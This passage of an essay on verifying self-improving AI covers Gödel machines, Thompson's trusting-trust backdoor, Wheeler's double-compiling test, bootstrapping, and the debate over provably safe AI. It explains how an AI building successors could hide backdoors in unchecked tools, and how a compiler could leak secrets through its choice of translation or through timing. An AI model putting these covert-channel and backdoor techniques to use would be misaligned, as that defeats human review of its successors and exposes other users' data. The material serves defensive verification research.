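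One of Payor's readers suggested accepting a small risk in each generation, as long as the risks shrink fast enough to keep the total low. Scrivens studied a similar limit on total risk. Payor answered that we would still need a reason to trust the probabilities. Such a limit doesn't protect an agent that underestimates the risk in the same way every time.

### The Gödel machine

A decade before the work on tiling agents, Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It works as follows:

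1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its surroundings, and a utility function, which measures success and counts the cost of computing.
2. The searcher runs many small programs that each try to produce a rewrite and a proof about it.
3. It looks for a proof that making the rewrite now has a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and searching further.
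4. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which can change any part of its software, including the proof searcher.

The comparison in step 3 stops the machine from accepting a small gain too early. Suppose it has found a rewrite that saves 1 percent but would prevent a later one that saves 50 percent. If waiting for the second rewrite is better, the required statement is false, and a machine with true axioms will not prove it. Schmidhuber calls each rewrite "globally optimal" in this sense, though it is only the best choice given the machine's axioms and its way of searching.

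Schmidhuber accepts that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove to be one, but argues that when no such proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". A real machine must also ignore improvements whose proofs need too much time or memory. Rice's theorem does not worry Schmidhuber, because it is about infinitely many possible inputs and a real machine meets only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

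Compiler developers can accomplish a lot without proving that a change helps, because they can measure its effect. Nobody proved that Magellan's inlining rule would make Clang faster. Such a proof would need axioms about the processor's memory and the programs that people will compile. The experiment with Souper and Clang showed that proving a change correct doesn't guarantee a benefit.

Löb's theorem causes trouble even for rewrites that look easy to justify. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine could readily prove the benefit of doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher. But finding rewrites sooner is useful only if those rewrites are improvements. The machine can establish that each rewrite will come with a proof in its own system, but in general it cannot conclude from this that the rewrite will help. It would have to justify the speedup in some other way, such as by showing that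 it frees time for the main task.

In practice, developers have abandoned the proofs. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that today's self-improving AI systems rely on tests and statistical estimates. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, rewrites the code that directs a language model and uses outside benchmarks to check whether a change has helped. Löb's theorem doesn't limit such a system, because the system never tries to prove that its successor is better.

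According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, most self-improvement loops soon level off. Self-Refine, in which a language model criticizes and revises its own answers, stops improving after a few rounds, and models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. The researchers suspect that lasting self-improvement requires a system that can accurately simulate its own workings, which they think current models can do only in part.

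## What a correctness proof does not cover

A sound proof covers only what its specification mentions. Most of the miscompilations that Csmith found in CompCert, for example, came from a part of the compiler that had no proof. Anyone who checks a program's source code, by reading it or by proving it correct, also relies on a compiler to translate it correctly into machine code, and an older compiler that nobody checked may have produced that compiler.

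### A change that no source code shows

Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), starts with a harmless example. C programmers write \n for the newline character. Suppose the developers of a C compiler written in C want to add \v for the vertical tab, whose character code is 11.

1. They add a rule to the compiler's source that \v means 11, and compile it with the old compiler.
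2. The new compiler understands \v, so they can rewrite the rule to define \v simply as \v. They compile the source again with the new compiler.

The number 11 is no longer in the source, but every later compiler inherits it from the one before. Thompson called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen".

If someone had typed 12 by mistake in step 1, every later compiler would have inherited 12. These compilers would have the same source code as the correct one and would reproduce themselves just as exactly. The same source code can therefore have two different fixed points, and GCC's comparison of stages 2 and 3 would succeed for both.

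A deliberate change, such as a backdoor that the compiler adds to other programs, can persist in the same way. Thompson concluded that checking source code, however thoroughly, cannot protect people who run code written by someone they don't trust. A similar change in a lower-level tool, or in the processor's built-in code, would be even harder to find. So if an AI builds its successor with tools that nobody else has checked, reading the successor's source code is not enough to rule out such a change.

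### Checking with a second compiler

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test that uses a second compiler, T, from an independent source. Let S be the source code of the suspect compiler and A its machine code. In the most common case, the developers say that they made A by having the compiler compile itself. The test then works as follows:

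1. Compile S with T to produce a compiler X.
2. Compile S with X to produce a compiler Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X and A usually consist of different instructions, because T generates code in its own way. But if T translates S correctly and A behaves as S specifies, X and A produce the same output when they compile S, as GCC's stages 1 and 2 do. Y and A are therefore identical. In the vertical tab example, T would supply the correct number, 11, and a compiler that had inherited 12 would fail the comparison.

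T can be slow and produce slow programs. It can even contain hidden changes of its own, as long as they don't affect this test. But it must interpret S as intended, and, as in the three-stage build, the suspect compiler's output must depend only on its input. TinyCC, a small compiler, broke the second condition by storing some 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes without setting the other two, so its output depended on what was already in memory.

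The test also fails if T and A both contain the same hidden change. Wheeler considers this unlikely when unrelated organizations wrote the two compilers, and repeating the test with other compilers makes it even less likely. A verified compiler would make a good T even if its code were too slow for everyday use.

Wheeler applied the test to GCC 3.0.4, with Intel's compiler as T. The results differed at first because GCC's build process copied one library from stage 1 to stage 2 instead of recompiling it, so the finished file contained code from two compilers. Once he fixed this, Y and A were identical. He also tested a small Lisp compiler that another researcher had corrupted on purpose. It could reproduce itself perfectly but failed the comparison, and Wheeler could see from the differences that it treated the login program specially.

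A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code, so someone still has to check that the source is harmless. The test also covers only the compiler. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) showed that other build tools can pass on hidden changes too.

Silva and Pereira (2025), in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers*, propose a check that needs no second compiler. It calculates one number from the source code and another from the machine code, using Gödel's method. Each symbol gets a number, which becomes the exponent of a prime. If a, + and b have the numbers 4, 3 and 7, then a + b becomes 2⁴ × 3³ × 5⁷ = 33,750,000. Changing any symbol changes the result, because every whole number splits into primes in only one way.

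The two numbers match only if the machine code contains the same statements as the source, in the same order. That rules out much of what an optimizing compiler does, such as removing unnecessary statements or moving statements out of loops.

Wheeler's comparison can allow any optimization because S completely determines what Y should be. The comparison would not work for an AI that designs its successor, because two independent AIs asked to write a better compiler would write different programs, and the difference would not be evidence of tampering.

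### Starting from 357 bytes

Another remedy is to stop relying on an old compiler at all. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) describes how Guix, a system for building and distributing free software, builds more than 22,000 packages starting from a 357-byte program. The program's source lists its bytes in base 16, with comments. Anyone can compare the source with the program digit by digit, which is why the Guix project counts the program itself as source code.

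This program builds a slightly more convenient one, which builds another, and so on through simple assemblers and small C compilers to GCC. Lynn's chain of tiny compilers grew similarly. Every step has human-readable source code, which people still have to read.

When Guix announced this, running the first steps still required a 25 MB program and an operating system. Zakaria used a language model to help finish a similar chain that reaches a recent version of Clang (*A C++ toolchain from 357 bytes, in Bazel*, 2026). An automatic check lists two programs that the build runs but did not produce: the 357-byte program and an ordinary command shell, which is far larger. The check doesn't cover the operating system's core or the processor.

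These methods shrink the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold in practice, but they can't eliminate it. Even CakeML's theorem about its own machine code has one, because HOL4, the theorem prover that checked it, had to be compiled and runs on a computer.

### Correct outputs that leak secrets

Even if the machine code matches the source and the source meets its specification, the specification may allow something harmful. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Chlipala gives the example of an email server that must send an employee a list of his messages in any order. This freedom lets the server save time by using the order in which the messages are stored. But the server could also put the newest message first if the boss has received a certain email and the oldest first otherwise. Every list would meet the specification, but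 its order would reveal whether the boss had received that email.

A compiler has much more freedom than this because a program has many correct translations. Suppose a company runs a compiler for many customers who want to keep their source code secret. To double a number x, the compiler can shift it one place to the left or add it to itself. Each choice could encode one binary digit of another customer's code, so a program that doubles numbers in 1,000 places could carry 125 characters of that code.

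The compiler's correctness theorem would still be true, because it compares one source program with its translation. Detecting the leak would require comparing two runs of the same source program with different secrets elsewhere. The usual remedy is to require noninterference, which means that what an observer can see stays the same when only the secrets change.

Running time can leak secrets too. A server that always lists messages in the same order might still take longer to answer when the boss's inbox is full. An ordinary correctness theorem ignores running time, so a compiler can make programs faster without violating it.

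Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password by comparing all eight letters, even after it finds a wrong one, so that every attempt takes equally long. A compiler could save time by making the program stop at the first wrong letter. The program would give the same answers, but its running time would reveal how many letters at the start were right. Someone could then guess the letters one at a time, in at most 208 attempts (8 × 26) instead of up to about 209 billion (26⁸).

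A specification that includes total running time can still miss leaks. Chlipala notes that another program on the same machine might observe when the server writes to memory, even if every answer takes the same total time. Whoever writes the specification therefore has to anticipate each kind of leak.

### A menu of safe behaviours

Allowing only one translation of each program would stop the compiler from encoding secrets in its choices, but it would also prevent new optimizations. As a compromise, Chlipala proposes that people define a menu of acceptable deterministic behaviours and let the system choose one. The system then "gets to surprise us exactly once", because afterwards its behaviour stays within what people have already approved.

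For the email server, the menu might contain sorting by date, by sender or by subject. Whichever the server uses, the order depends only on the employee's own messages. Chlipala has used a similar rule to prove that compilers don't introduce timing leaks. Each run of the compiler must settle on one deterministic behaviour, which only non-secret information may influence.

Even if a secret did influence the choice, having few behaviours to choose from would limit how much of the secret could leak. Choosing one of 1,024 behaviours can reveal at most 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But a system that chooses again each time it builds a successor can reveal more each time, so the rule must also cover how successors choose.

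Someone also has to know that every option on the menu is safe. That is fairly easy when the options are ways of sorting email. Chlipala also imagines a menu of designs for future factories that all "somehow" respect human rights, but nobody knows how to write that menu.

### Why a compiler is easier to specify than an AI

Given definitions of C and the machine language, CompCert's correctness statement takes only one line. It is short because the source program already determines what the compiled program may do, so the statement doesn't have to define what a good program would do.

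An AI successor meant to be more capable can't have the same kind of specification. If it had to behave exactly like its predecessor, it could run faster or use fewer resources but not improve in any other way. Requiring a higher test score is not enough, because the score on a timed test can rise while true performance falls.

Some tasks, such as finding proofs, avoid this problem because an answer is easy to check even when it is hard to find. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes another example, in which a neural network learned to add numbers and an automatic process turned what it had learned into Python code. A proof tool then verified that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those the network had never seen. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and it was possible partly because everyone agrees on what a correct sum is.

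For an AI with more general abilities, designers can instead list properties that every successor must have. Some of these concern only the program's inputs and outputs. Others concern the program's effects on the world, and proving these properties requires a mathematical model of the affected part of the world.

| Property | What the proof needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A program uses only its own memory | a definition of the machine language | whether its answers are right or harmless |
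| Nobody can log in without the right password | a model of the login system | whether someone has stolen the password |
| A DNA synthesizer never makes certain sequences | a list of the sequences and a model of the machine | dangerous sequences that are not on the list |
| A robot never hits anyone | a model of the robot and its surroundings | situations that the model omits |
| A chatbot never gives harmful advice | a definition of harm and a model of how people use advice | nobody can yet state this property precisely |

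Limits on memory and access are especially useful for controlling a self-improving AI, because a small verified program can enforce them from outside, however capable its successors are. But they don't cover everything an AI can affect. For example, an AI that is allowed to send messages can influence the people who read them without breaking any rule about files or passwords.

### The argument over proving AI safe

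Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) go further in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposing that a powerful AI should come with a model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm will never occur.

They argue that testing alone misses too much. ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

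Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) replies that engineers' models of bridges give estimates, not guarantees. Dickson also cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make its onboard software fail. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

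Dickson argues that the models are the harder problem. To prove that a new virus is harmless, someone might have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because a true statement or a real photograph used in the wrong context can mislead people.

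A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that nobody needs to simulate a whole body to stop a machine from making known pathogens. The objection holds for properties that people can reduce to a list, but it doesn't help with a pathogen that an AI has just invented, which is one of the cases that worry people most.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

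(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This makes the assumption explicit, but small risks still add up, as they do when a gate judges one successor after another. For a 99 percent chance of no errors over 10,000 steps, the chance of error at each step must be no more than about one in a million, and someone has to justify the claim that it is that low.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan to harm people would need to predict the world well, so good models of the world must be possible. But a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do, while a planner only has to predict what its chosen plan will do and can correct mistakes along the way. An AI's predictions could also be accurate without anyone being able to understand the model behind them.

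They suggest modelling human behaviour as a range of possible reactions and writing a proof that covers them all. This avoids predicting exactly what people will do, but a wide range makes the proof hard to complete. If the model allows people to misuse any information they receive, no useful answer can be proved harmless.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a middle position, supporting formal verification as one method among several but objecting that many papers claim too much for it. Since 2024, AI has made proofs much easier to produce, which weakens any argument based on how few systems have them. But this mainly helps the verifier, and doesn't establish what counts as harm or whether a model of the world is right.

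Newer research tries to have AI supply the model as well. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn to predict its surroundings while building a simpler, symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. Researchers can already measure the error of such simplifications in some cases, but the paper presents the complete system as a goal.

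The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) concludes that a world model's safety cannot be inferred from its predictive accuracy alone. A self-driving car's model might predict ordinary traffic almost perfectly and still be wrong about a child running into the road. If a proof of the car's safety relies on that prediction, the proof can be valid in the model even though the car hits the child.
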